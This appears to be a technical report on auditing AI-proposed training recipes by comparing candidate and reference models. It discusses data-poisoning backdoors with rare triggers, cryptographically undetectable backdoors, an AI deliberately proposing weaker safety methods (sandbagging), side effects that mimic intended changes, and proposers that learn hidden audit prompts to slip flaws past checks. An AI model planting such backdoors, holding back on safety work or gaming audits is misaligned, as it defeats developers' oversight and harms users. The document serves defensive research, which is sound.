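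The researchers now knew that the model was more likely to fulfill a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. On 120 prompts of this kind, it gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time. They averaged the activation differences from 150 examples into one vector, confirmed by steering that it controlled the behavior, and ranked all the training pairs by their similarity to the vector. Then they retrained the model without the top pairs, or with the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs switched. The table gives the resulting rate of harmful answers and the cost of each ranking.

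| Ranking method | 3,000 pairs removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 switched | Cost of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.78% | 6.67% | 4.96% | – |
| Activation vector | 5.13% | 2.86% | 1.66% | $30 |
| Gradients | 3.75% | 5.78% | 2.51% | $320 |
| Language model rating toxicity | 3.48% | 3.61% | 3.73% | $500 |

The activation vector gave the best result overall, but the other two rankings did better when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs. Switching 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate to 4.96%, so part of the apparent success of switching doesn't depend on choosing the right pairs. Removing 8% of the dataset still left more than a third of the harmful answers, so the removed pairs were much of the cause but not all of it.

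Removing whole sources worked better. When the researchers removed everything from the four of the 20 models that were most over-represented among the accepted answers in the top 3,000 pairs, the rate fell to 2.33%. It fell to 1.17% with a variant of the ranking that kept the 150 vectors separate. Grouping also helped Cleve and Zeller, who needed 470 tests to isolate one faulty change among 8,721 edits to a program, but only 97 after they grouped the edits by function and location. An AI-proposed dataset will often have natural groups too, such as examples that share a prompt template or came from the same model. If developers require the proposing AI to record these groups, they can split the data by group instead of into arbitrary shards.

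## Which flaws leave no difference that the comparison can show?

Developers need to find a difference before they can trace its cause, but some flaws never produce one that the comparison can show, even with good prompts, a well-trained crosscoder and enough seeds to rule out chance. The flaw may appear only with a trigger, be present in both models, or be just a missing improvement. It may also look like the change that developers wanted, or come from a proposer with information about what they will check.

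### A trigger that none of the text contains

Suppose a candidate behaves exactly like the reference unless a prompt contains a certain phrase, and no text in the comparison contains that phrase. The two models' answers then match. Their activations also match, apart from ordinary noise, because nothing in the text activates the part of the network that responds to the phrase. A latent for the phrase would not reduce a crosscoder's error on any token, so training does not push it to learn one. The weights differ, but nobody can read that difference directly.

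Diffing agents had trouble even with triggers that were only rare. Bricken and colleagues found relevant latents in a sleeper agent, but some of the text they used came from the agent's training data and contained the trigger.

A comparison can miss a flaw because its tests leave out a kind of situation, not only because they leave out a secret phrase. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reports that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that target the behavior, including a faulty hacking exercise that has no solution within the permitted targets. If two models never face such a situation during a comparison, developers can't learn that one of them would break the rules in it.

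#### How few examples a trigger needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a large amount of good data would dilute a few bad examples. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each dataset that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. They trained 72 models in total, with three seeds per configuration.

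A hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The models still refused when the trigger was missing or replaced with a similar phrase. They also scored about the same on standard benchmarks as models fine-tuned without the poisoned examples, so comparing a candidate with a matched reference on those benchmarks did not reveal the flaw.

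Reading a sample of the data is not a reliable safeguard either. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that such small amounts of poisoned text become harder to find by sampling as datasets grow. If 250 of 100,000 examples are bad, someone who reads 500 at random has a 29% chance of seeing none of them (our calculation), and may not recognize the ones they do see.

These experiments covered only simple behaviors, and more complex ones may need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors from pretraining survive realistic post-training. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

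#### What Goldwasser and colleagues proved

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are impossible to find in practice. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

The first construction uses a digital signature, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a signature check to the network, and a valid signature in the input overrides the normal output. This works with any training procedure, assuming that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on them.

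Someone without the secret key then can't find an input on which the clean and backdoored models differ, however many queries they can feasibly make. The same is true of a diffing agent, however it chooses its prompts. But the proof covers only querying, so someone who inspects the network itself may still find the signature check.

With the second construction, no efficient test can tell whether the network has a backdoor, even given all the weights and the training data. But the proof covers only two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, and it needs more specific assumptions. For one kind, certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) must be hard to solve, and for the other, it must be hard to find a hidden pattern in random data. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser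 and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor can survive gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that developers use to train language models.

In both constructions, the adversary delivers a finished model. An AI system that only proposes a recipe has less control if developers run the training themselves, choose the architecture and generate their own random numbers. Developers should therefore be especially wary of a proposal that comes with its own starting weights or source of randomness.

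#### Backdoors that a model learns from examples

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers language models that pick up a backdoor only from the labels of poisoned training examples. The central argument is that if training on such examples installs a rule for recognizing triggers, the rule can be learned from examples, so a defender with as many labeled examples can learn it by running the same training. Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for anyone to learn from examples.

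Kaneko tested this with two secret rules on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as prompts. One rule depended on the number at a single position, and the other combined all 16 numbers in a way that is hard to learn. The table shows how accurately the attacker's and the defender's models distinguished new trigger inputs from other inputs after training on 10,000 trigger examples. Guessing would give 50%.

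| Secret rule | Attacker's models | Defender's models |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| All 16 numbers combined | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the harder rule, the attacker's models largely memorized their training examples but could not recognize new triggers. The attacker never succeeded with a rule that the defender could not recover.

However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights alone does not provide them. In one experiment, an existing method searched for likely trigger phrases using only the backdoored model. It supplied good enough examples when the trigger was one or two phrases. When the trigger required ten phrases at once, the defender usually failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also required knowing what response the trigger produces. The proof doesn't cover backdoors written directly into the weights,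 or training inputs optimized against a secret key.

Developers who check an AI-proposed dataset have an advantage here because they have the examples that would have taught the trigger. They should run both models on the prompts in that dataset as well as on ordinary text. The candidate will differ from the reference on many of these prompts because it trained on them, so developers should look for small groups of prompts where it differs unusually. This won't work if the recipe has no fixed dataset, or if the data carries a behavior indirectly, as number sequences did in subliminal learning.

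A second reply is to continue the comparison after release. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, suggests training a smaller copy of a model on text without the trigger, then watching for inputs on which the two models' predictions diverge. It presents this as a research question, not a tested defense. The reference model might serve the same purpose without extra training. Developers could run it on a sample of real conversations and inspect those where the candidate's predictions differ most from the reference's. This could reveal a trigger when someone first uses it, though perhaps not before it has done harm.

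### A flaw that both models share

Comparing two models shows only how they differ, so it hides anything they have in common. That is useful when they share a harmless habit, such as naming every cat and dog Barnaby, but if both models habitually inserted security holes into code, the comparison would hide that too.

The comparison cannot show a flaw that the candidate and the reference share. Both may inherit the flaw from the starting model. If someone had planted a backdoor by poisoning that model's pretraining data, as Souly and colleagues did in their experiments, both would begin with it. The flaw could also come from the trusted recipe, for example if a saboteur model had written some of its data. The comparison would miss this flaw if the AI-proposed recipe had it too, perhaps because it reuses the same data.

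Recipes that use a model's own text, as most did in the study by Chen and colleagues, can pass on that model's existing flaws. The study's ban on text from stronger models doesn't prevent this. The researchers cite work in which consistency training, which teaches a model to respond alike to different versions of a prompt, reinforced misaligned tendencies. A comparison would show only the increase in misbehavior. If the starting model and the reference both misbehave in 5% of answers and the candidate misbehaves in 8%, developers see a difference of 3 percentage points and may overlook the other 5.

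The easiest precaution is to report how often each model misbehaves, as well as the difference between the two rates. This reveals flaws that the models share, but only in behaviors that developers have thought to test.

Finding an unfamiliar shared flaw requires a model that doesn't have it. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Qwen with Llama, Qwen's latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party stood out because Llama didn't have it. Two fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B would probably both have kept the latent, and it would have looked like any other shared latent. Wheeler's defense against a dishonest compiler likewise relies on a second compiler without the same trap.

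Using another developer's model as the reference has two drawbacks. Differences between pretrained models can easily be larger than the effects of fine-tuning, so the search produces many false leads, as it did for Qwen and Llama. The other developer's model may also have learned from the same flawed text. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that users could then bypass the model's safeguards. Any other model trained on the same repositories might have the same weakness.

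### A proposal that achieves less than it could

An AI system could also do harm by proposing a mediocre training method. Suppose the trusted recipe closes 10% of the gap to perfect behavior on a sycophancy benchmark, the AI's proposal closes 26%, and the same AI could have found a method that closes 60%. The candidate has no bad habits and is better than the reference. Studying these two models cannot reveal the important difference, which is between the candidate and a third model that nobody has trained.

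An AI system could therefore work hard on capabilities and hold back on safety without ever producing a model that looks suspicious. To notice the shortfall in safety, developers need an estimate of what was achievable.

#### Human researchers as a yardstick

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten alignment failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing results. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of them, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

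For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study (the figure in the paper is 82% for the best method). An agent that held back and closed only 30% would still have looked better than the experts. Anthropic's agents also outperformed human researchers in an earlier project on how to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. Human estimates may therefore become less useful just when AI systems become capable enough for holding back to matter. People who could revise their ideas over several days would set a higher standard than the ones in this study.

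#### Rival proposals as a yardstick

If another AI system closes 40% of the gap on the same model with the same resources, developers know that at least 40% was achievable and that a proposal closing 26% fell short. But comparing AI systems can't establish an upper limit. If they all close 26%, that may be the best possible result, or they may all have missed the same idea.

That second possibility is realistic. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power seeking used preference training. The agents all ran on the same model, read the same literature survey and shared their results, so the opinions of five such agents are far from independent.

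Chen and colleagues also ran agents that could submit only methods that a judge model rated novel enough. For both power seeking and sycophancy, these agents matched or beat the earlier scores on the benchmarks they were optimizing. On the Petri audit, the novel method did much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. The ordinary search had therefore missed a better method for power seeking that the same AI model could find, although nothing suggests this was deliberate.

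Thirty runs in which the agents started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which they chose their own direction. This is weak evidence that the agents were making a full effort. They may have been near the limit of what they could find, but an agent that was deliberately underperforming could do so from any starting point.

Rivals should therefore come from different developers, work separately and have equal time and computing power. As with any winning recipe, developers should retrain the best rival method with new seeds before they treat its score as achievable.

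Sometimes developers already have a better result to compare with. The released Claude Opus 4.8 scored 7 points higher on the audit than the version trained on Claude Sonnet 5's data. This shows a better result was achievable, but not that Sonnet 5 held back, since Sonnet 5 had limited time and could change only the data. Developers could create more such cases by giving an AI system problems for which they have good unpublished solutions. If the system does well on ordinary problems but repeatedly falls short on safety problems of similar difficulty, they have reason to investigate. But a system that recognizes these problems as tests could do its best on them and hold back elsewhere.

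### A side effect that looks like the intended change

Developers usually ignore the intended change when they look for problems, because they expect it. They may then also ignore an unwanted change that looks the same or comes with it.

The sycophancy remedy, which trains a model to stand by its answer when a user objects, shows how this can happen. Chen and colleagues' example describes the first answer as consistent with the evidence, but its summary of the data mentions no check that the answer was correct. If some first answers are wrong and the user's objection is right, the same training teaches the model to dismiss the correction.

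Suppose developers test both models on 1,000 conversations in which the user objects to the first answer. In 600 the model was right, and in 400 the user is right. The numbers are invented:

| Situation | Reference stands by its answer | Candidate stands by its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, user wrong (600) | 50% | 85% |
| Model wrong, user right (400) | 30% | 70% |

On a benchmark made up only of the first kind of conversation, the candidate's score rises from 50% to 85%. The share of all conversations that end with the correct answer also rises, from 58% to 63%. But users with a justified correction now succeed only 30% of the time, down from 70%. The gap between how often the model gives way to users who are right and to users who are wrong has shrunk from 20 points to 15, so the candidate resists correction more without being any better at distinguishing justified corrections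 from mistaken ones.

A language model that summarized the differences might write that the candidate "stands by its answers more often". That description fits both rows of the table, and developers would probably take it as confirmation that the proposal worked. A crosscoder might have a single latent for standing firm, and steering with it would change both kinds of conversation. Methods that group similar differences are especially likely to hide this problem.

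Researchers who design such training take the risk seriously. In the study by Chen and colleagues, one of the human ideas for reducing deception includes cases in which the model is pressured toward the truth, because training only on examples of resisting pressure could produce a model that "reflexively contradicts users". The agents' best method for reducing deception pairs false statements that the model should correct with true ones that it should accept. These precautions show that a recipe can guard against the side effect, but not how often it occurs.

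Before looking at the results, developers should write down where the behavior is supposed to change and where it should stay the same. For sycophancy, they can write pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the user is right, then measure the two kinds separately. They can also train another reference model with the same method but include justified corrections that the model should accept. If this reference resists mistaken users as well as the candidate does but accepts more corrections from users who are right, the candidate's stubbornness was avoidable.

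This works best for questions with known answers. When a user objects to a moral judgment or a business plan, developers may not agree on whether the model should back down. They can also only write such tests for side effects they have thought of. Anthropic's researchers examined the internal changes behind an apparent success instead of setting them aside, and that is how they found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had become better at recognizing tests as its scores improved.

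### A proposer that knows what developers will check

If an AI system knows the prompts and methods that developers will use, it can search for a recipe whose side effects they won't reveal. Selecting from many recipes can have the same effect without a deliberate search. Suppose a certain kind of flawed recipe has a 10% chance of passing the comparison by luck. If the system submits 20 variants and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Developers who see only the successful variant won't know how many failed before it.

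#### Keeping the inputs secret

Chen and colleagues told their agents which benchmarks would determine the score but showed them none of the test questions. They did not identify the held-out benchmark, and they stored its data under a separate user account that the agents could not read. None of the agents' attempts to copy a benchmark's format or mislead the reviewer reached the top three on the leaderboard. The precautions seem to have worked, but the agents were not trying hard to evade detection.

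The hidden prompts also become less secret as they are used. A pass-or-fail verdict reveals little about them, but an agent that submits hundreds of recipes can learn from the pattern of verdicts, and a detailed report reveals much more. Developers therefore need one set of prompts for feedback and another for the final check, and they should replace the final set once its results have influenced later proposals. They should also not have the proposing model write the hidden prompts, since it could probably guess what another copy of itself would ask.

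Keeping the prompts perfectly secret makes it harder to design a recipe around them, but it doesn't expose every flaw. A backdoor with a sufficiently rare trigger will pass the comparison on almost any prompts that developers choose.

#### Varying the methods

Developers can also vary their methods, for example by combining a diffing agent, output scores and a crosscoder. If each misses a certain flaw 30% of the time and the misses are independent, all three miss it 2.7% of the time. But if all three use the same text and miss the flaw because its trigger is absent, they still miss it together 30% of the time. Varying the text may therefore matter more than varying the methods. A proposer may know the common methods from published research, even if developers don't say which ones they use.

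Defenses that depend on a particular setting have a similar weakness. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to a classifier's inputs can disable a backdoor that relies on small changes to the input. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that survives it.

Forethought suggests that AI companies may have to restrict information about their audits and data filters, and that defenders may need to move last. For a comparison, this means choosing the final prompts and methods only after the proposal can no longer be changed. Developers should also keep the data, code and both models so they can repeat the comparison when better methods appear. Forethought leaves open whether an attacker who knows the audit methods can reliably evade them. It proposes testing this with exercises in which one team plants hidden behavior and another looks for it,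 first using fixed search methods and then adapting them in response to the first team.

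## How much compute does the comparison need?

A comparison can take less compute than one training run or several times as much, depending on how long the training takes, how often developers repeat it and how closely they examine the results. They use compute for reference runs, repeated candidate runs, sampling answers, storing activations, training crosscoders and interpreting what they find.

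Most of the comparison's compute can be estimated with two standard formulas. A model with N parameters performs about 2ND operations to read or write D tokens, one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Training on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, with 2ND to read the text and roughly 4ND to work out how to change the weights.

The table applies these estimates to a hypothetical case, so all its figures are calculated rather than measured. The starting model has 8 billion parameters, each recipe has 200 million tokens, and developers train three models with each recipe. They also train a crosscoder with 131,072 latents on 100 million token pairs. Each activation vector has 4,096 numbers.

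| Item | Estimate | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| One training run | 6ND | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Three reference runs | 3 × 6ND | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three candidate runs | 3 × 6ND | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1,000 answers of 500 tokens from each of the six models | 2ND | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Activations from one candidate and one reference | 2 × 2ND | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| One pass of crosscoder training | 6 × crosscoder parameters × token pairs | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |

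The crosscoder has about 2.1 billion parameters, since each latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector for each model. The crosscoder and its activations take 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly half of one training run. The six training runs take 5.8 × 10¹⁹, so by this measure repetition takes far more compute than the crosscoder. If the crosscoder uses a middle layer, developers can stop each forward pass there and save almost half of the compute for the activations.

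A smaller dictionary takes less compute to train, but both models still have to run over the same tokens. Kassem and colleagues used about 20,000 latents for their largest Llama models and got comparable results with a dictionary more than six times as large. In this example, training the smaller dictionary on their 200 million tokens would take 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, but running both models over those tokens would take 6.4 × 10¹⁸. Computing the average activation difference over the first five tokens of 10,000 texts takes only 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, a six-thousandth of one training run.

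Comparing sampled answers takes a lot of compute when the behavior is rare. To tell a failure rate of 1 in 5,000 from 1 in 10,000, developers need about 235,000 answers per model. Generating these answers at 500 tokens each takes 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. A judge with 100 billion parameters uses another 4.7 × 10¹⁹ operations to read them all, as much as five training runs. Developers can avoid most of the judge's compute by first using a small classifier to filter out the clearly harmless answers.

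### Chip-hours, storage and interpretation

The crosscoder can take more chip time than the training runs. The pretraining runs by Tice and colleagues work out to about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on each H100. At that rate, one training run in the example takes about 8 hours and all six take 50.

Jiralerspong and Bricken report that collecting activations for one pair of models took three H100s about 24 hours, and that training each crosscoder took one H100 another 24 hours. That is 96 chip-hours, almost twice as many as the six training runs. They went through their 100 million activation pairs about twice, which doubles the estimate for crosscoder training to 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, but at the rate above the whole job would still have taken about five hours. Some of the extra time may have gone into matching text between two models with different tokens, a step the candidate and the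 reference don't need.

Dictionary training can use its hardware much better. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind trained sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Training one with about 131,000 latents ran at about half the chips' theoretical maximum speed. But to train just one autoencoder on the 9-billion-parameter model without waiting for data, the team had to read more than a gibibyte of activations per second from disk, so they had several training jobs share servers that read the data once for all of them.

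So repeating the training takes the most compute when training runs are long or the crosscoder software is efficient. At the measured 96 chip-hours, one crosscoder takes as much compute as training the example model on 2.3 billion tokens. If a recipe uses only a few million tokens, developers could train hundreds of extra models with that much compute.

Developers can save some of that time by storing the activations. At 32-bit precision, the 100 million pairs take up about 3.3 terabytes. Lieberum and colleagues found that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. The savings add up because developers should train several crosscoders on the same pair of models. With the times that Jiralerspong and Bricken measured, three crosscoders take 144 chip-hours if they share activations and 288 if developers regenerate the activations for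 each one. Developers can also reuse a reference's activations for every later candidate on the same text. If they add a new candidate's own answers to the text, they have to run the reference on those answers.

Interpreting the latents may well cost the most money. For each experiment, Jiralerspong and Bricken sent about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1, or nearly four per latent. At an assumed price of one cent per query, that is $5,000, whereas 96 chip-hours at an assumed $3 each cost less than $300. Their figures exclude preliminary experiments and tuning. Developers who want only the differences can skip labeling the shared latents, which made up 90% of the dictionary.

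Someone then has to review the latents that seem important. The comparison of Llama and Qwen produced 602. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 50 hours and cost about $7,500 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers. Steering uses little compute but produces more to read. Kassem and colleagues tried nine open-ended prompts at 11 steering strengths, or 99 answers for each latent they tested.

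### Sharing the reference runs

Automated researchers like those of Chen and colleagues can train many short candidates from one starting model. If they make 150 proposals and each takes half an hour on one GPU, the search takes 75 GPU-hours. Training every candidate three times would take 225. If developers repeat only the winning proposal, they need two more runs of it and three runs of the reference recipe, for a total of 77.5 GPU-hours. They picked the winner partly because its first score was high, so a third fresh run is worth another half hour.

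The same three references can serve all 150 proposals if the proposals share a starting model, a training length and roughly the same form of data. If each proposal needed its own three, the references alone would take 225 GPU-hours. A matched substitute for preference pairs won't match a proposal made of single answers, but developers can keep one set of references for each common format, and each extra set takes 1.5 GPU-hours.

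One drawback of sharing is that if the references happen to be unusual, every comparison is off in the same direction. Suppose m candidates share the references, with a runs of each candidate and r reference runs. If all recipes vary equally, the variance of each difference is proportional to

1/a + 1/r,

and the total number of runs is ma + r. For a fixed total, the variance is smallest when r = a√m. With 150 candidates and one run of each, that means about 12 references, or six GPU-hours.

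Adding references improves the comparison only up to a point. If runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 4 points, increasing the references from 3 to 12 reduces the standard error of each comparison only from 4.6 to 4.2 points. Most of the remaining error comes from the candidate's own variation, which developers can reduce only by training that candidate again.

These totals cover only training. A crosscoder that took 96 chip-hours would more than double the compute for the whole search, though it would probably take somewhat less for the smaller models that Chen and colleagues used. It therefore makes sense to train one only for the winner and to use methods that need less compute on everything else. Computing the average activation difference for 150 models of 8 billion parameters takes at most 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, a fortieth of one training run in the example.

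#### What developers miss by checking only the winner

If developers check only the winning proposal, they can't weigh each proposal's benefits against its side effects. They wouldn't find out, for example, if the second-best recipe reduced sycophancy almost as much while leaving the model more willing to accept a justified correction. A reasonable compromise is to check a few leading proposals, such as the top five. Three fresh runs for each of the five, plus three references, bring the total to 84 GPU-hours.

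Developers also lose evidence about the AI system that made the proposals. Suppose that one proposal in 150 plants a harmful trait and scores badly. Developers discard it without examining it further, although it would be a good reason to distrust the other 149. In the search by Chen and colleagues, the agents could read and extend one another's code, so a flaw in an early method could have spread to many later ones. Examining the winner might reveal that flaw but wouldn't show where it started.

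### Reinforcement learning, pretraining and frontier models

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training text, so each run takes about 2ND operations to generate the text and 6ND to train on it, plus the compute for grading. Generation is also slow for the number of operations involved, because the model must finish each token before starting the next.

Testing can take even more compute than the training. Chen and colleagues expect that some of the harder failures will appear only during agentic work that lasts days, and that observing them reliably may take many long runs. If a failure occurs in 1% of tasks, developers need about 300 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If each task occupies one GPU for a day, testing one model takes 7,200 GPU-hours, and testing three candidates and three references takes 43,200.

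For pretraining, repeating the runs takes far more compute than anything else in the comparison. The runs by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 H100-hours each, so three runs of each of two recipes would take 120,000. Training a crosscoder for 96 H100-hours adds less than 0.1%. Developers who have enough compute for only one model per recipe should at least examine those models thoroughly, since even an elaborate analysis takes little compute compared with another run.

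Developers can sometimes share the early part of training across runs instead of starting each run from scratch. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the second stage of pretraining covered 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens. If a proposal affects only that stage, developers can run the first stage once and the second stage six times, which takes about 29,000 H100-hours instead of the 120,000 needed for six full runs. This leaves out any variation from the first stage, though, and Chang and colleagues found that the pretraining run accounted for about a third of the variance in how often models failed to refuse.

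The size of the final model matters less when the proposed dataset is small. Claude Sonnet 5's best solution for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 used about 2,400 examples. If these average 1,000 tokens, the dataset is about 1% as large as the one in the table, so a company that can train the checkpoint probably has enough compute for several runs with different seeds.

A second run may be infeasible when the training is a long reinforcement learning stage on a frontier model. Developers then have to use an earlier checkpoint or the previous released model as the reference, which confounds the comparison. They also have to estimate the noise floor from smaller training runs and assume that the large model varies about as much.

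### What large interpretability suites cost

Developers might want dictionaries for every layer rather than one, so that they don't miss a change elsewhere in the network. The two Gemma Scope projects give an idea of how much compute this takes. For the first, Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders, with over 30 million latents in total, on 4 to 16 billion tokens each. Training them all took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, so by the 6ND estimate the autoencoders took more than 6 × 10²² operations, as much as over 6,000 of the training runs in the table.

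*Gemma Scope* also required storing about 20 pebibytes of activations (one pebibyte is about 1.1 million gigabytes). The activations for eight billion tokens from one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took up about 100 tebibytes, and the project covered three places in every layer of two models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covers the newer Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, involved about 110 petabytes of stored data and dictionaries with over a trillion parameters in total.

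Comparing one candidate with a reference takes far less compute. A single layer and 100 million tokens are enough to start with, and even ten layers would take only a tiny fraction of the compute used for either suite.

Joining several layers in one dictionary is harder. In a straightforward implementation, the dictionary's parameters and operations both grow with the square of the number of layers, according to *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper on the newer suite. A dictionary for four layers would therefore take about 16 times as many operations as one for a single layer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues made the number of operations grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers by skipping calculations for inactive latents.

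McDougall and colleagues also initialized multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones, and fine-tuned the autoencoders for chat models from those for the corresponding pretrained models, instead of training from scratch. Developers could similarly initialize a crosscoder from an existing dictionary for the starting model that the candidate and the reference have in common. That dictionary should already contain most of the latents the two models share. But the crosscoders that McDougall and colleagues trained this way join layers of a single model. A crosscoder for two fine-tuned models might keep too many of its initial shared latents and be slow to learn latents exclusive to one model.

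### Do cheap substitutes predict side effects?

Developers can reduce the compute for each run by using a smaller model, training an adapter or stopping early. A model with 1 billion parameters takes an eighth as much compute to train as one with 8 billion, so developers can do 24 small runs per recipe instead of three large ones. If the standard deviation between runs is 4 points in both cases, the smallest difference they can detect at the 95% level falls from about 9 points to 2.3. However, the small runs measure the recipe's effect on a model the developers don't plan to use.

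There is little evidence that small models predict side effects in large ones. Chen and colleagues found that their methods' benefits carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, but their results for those models cover only the failure that each method was meant to fix. They also warn that a failure can be too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a test for it, yet become dangerous in a more capable successor. A small model could also cause false alarms, because it may lose abilities during training that a larger model would keep.

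The best evidence for small-scale tests comes from backdoors. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor at every model size they tried, so a test on their smallest model would have correctly predicted the result for their largest. Emergent misalignment is less predictable, since Schreiber and Goldstein found it in only some of their models. The examples that contribute most to the misalignment also differ from model to model, so a small model may react to different parts of the proposed data than the large one.

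Adapters such as LoRA save about a third of the operations, because training doesn't calculate a change for each frozen weight. That lowers the estimate from 6ND to roughly 4ND and saves a lot of memory. But in the experiments on subliminal learning, the trait passed to the student under low-rank training and not under full fine-tuning. A developer who tests with an adapter and then trains all the weights could therefore see side effects that the final model won't have, and may miss others that appear only when all the weights can change. This problem doesn't arise if the recipe itself uses an adapter.

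Stopping early can hide a side effect that develops later than the intended change, as misalignment did in DeepSeek-V3.1. Amplification can partly make up for this. Goodfire used it to reveal a change in a small OLMo model after only 5% of a training stage. Stopping early also skips later stages that might remove or worsen a side effect. Chen and colleagues did not test whether even the benefits of their methods last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

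Training on a sample of the data also takes less compute, but whether it works depends on how the flaw is spread. In the experiment with uniformly bad career advice, 5% of the examples caused as much misalignment as the full dataset. A rare backdoor, however, needs a certain number of examples rather than a certain share. A 5% sample of a dataset with 250 poisoned documents would contain about 12 of them, and in the pretraining experiments even 100 were too few to install a backdoor. The model trained on the sample would then look clean even though the full recipe installs the backdoor. Developers should therefore keep everything the AI system contributed and cut only the trusted data.

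A direct test of these substitutes would use the same pair of recipes to train candidates and references at several model sizes, then check whether the side effects found at the smallest size appear at the largest. Developers can gather this evidence without a special project. Whenever they scale up a proposal, they can list the side effects they expect in the large model based on the small runs, then compare that list with what they find. Until they have such records, they can use small runs to decide which side effects to check for, but they still have to check the model they intend to use.
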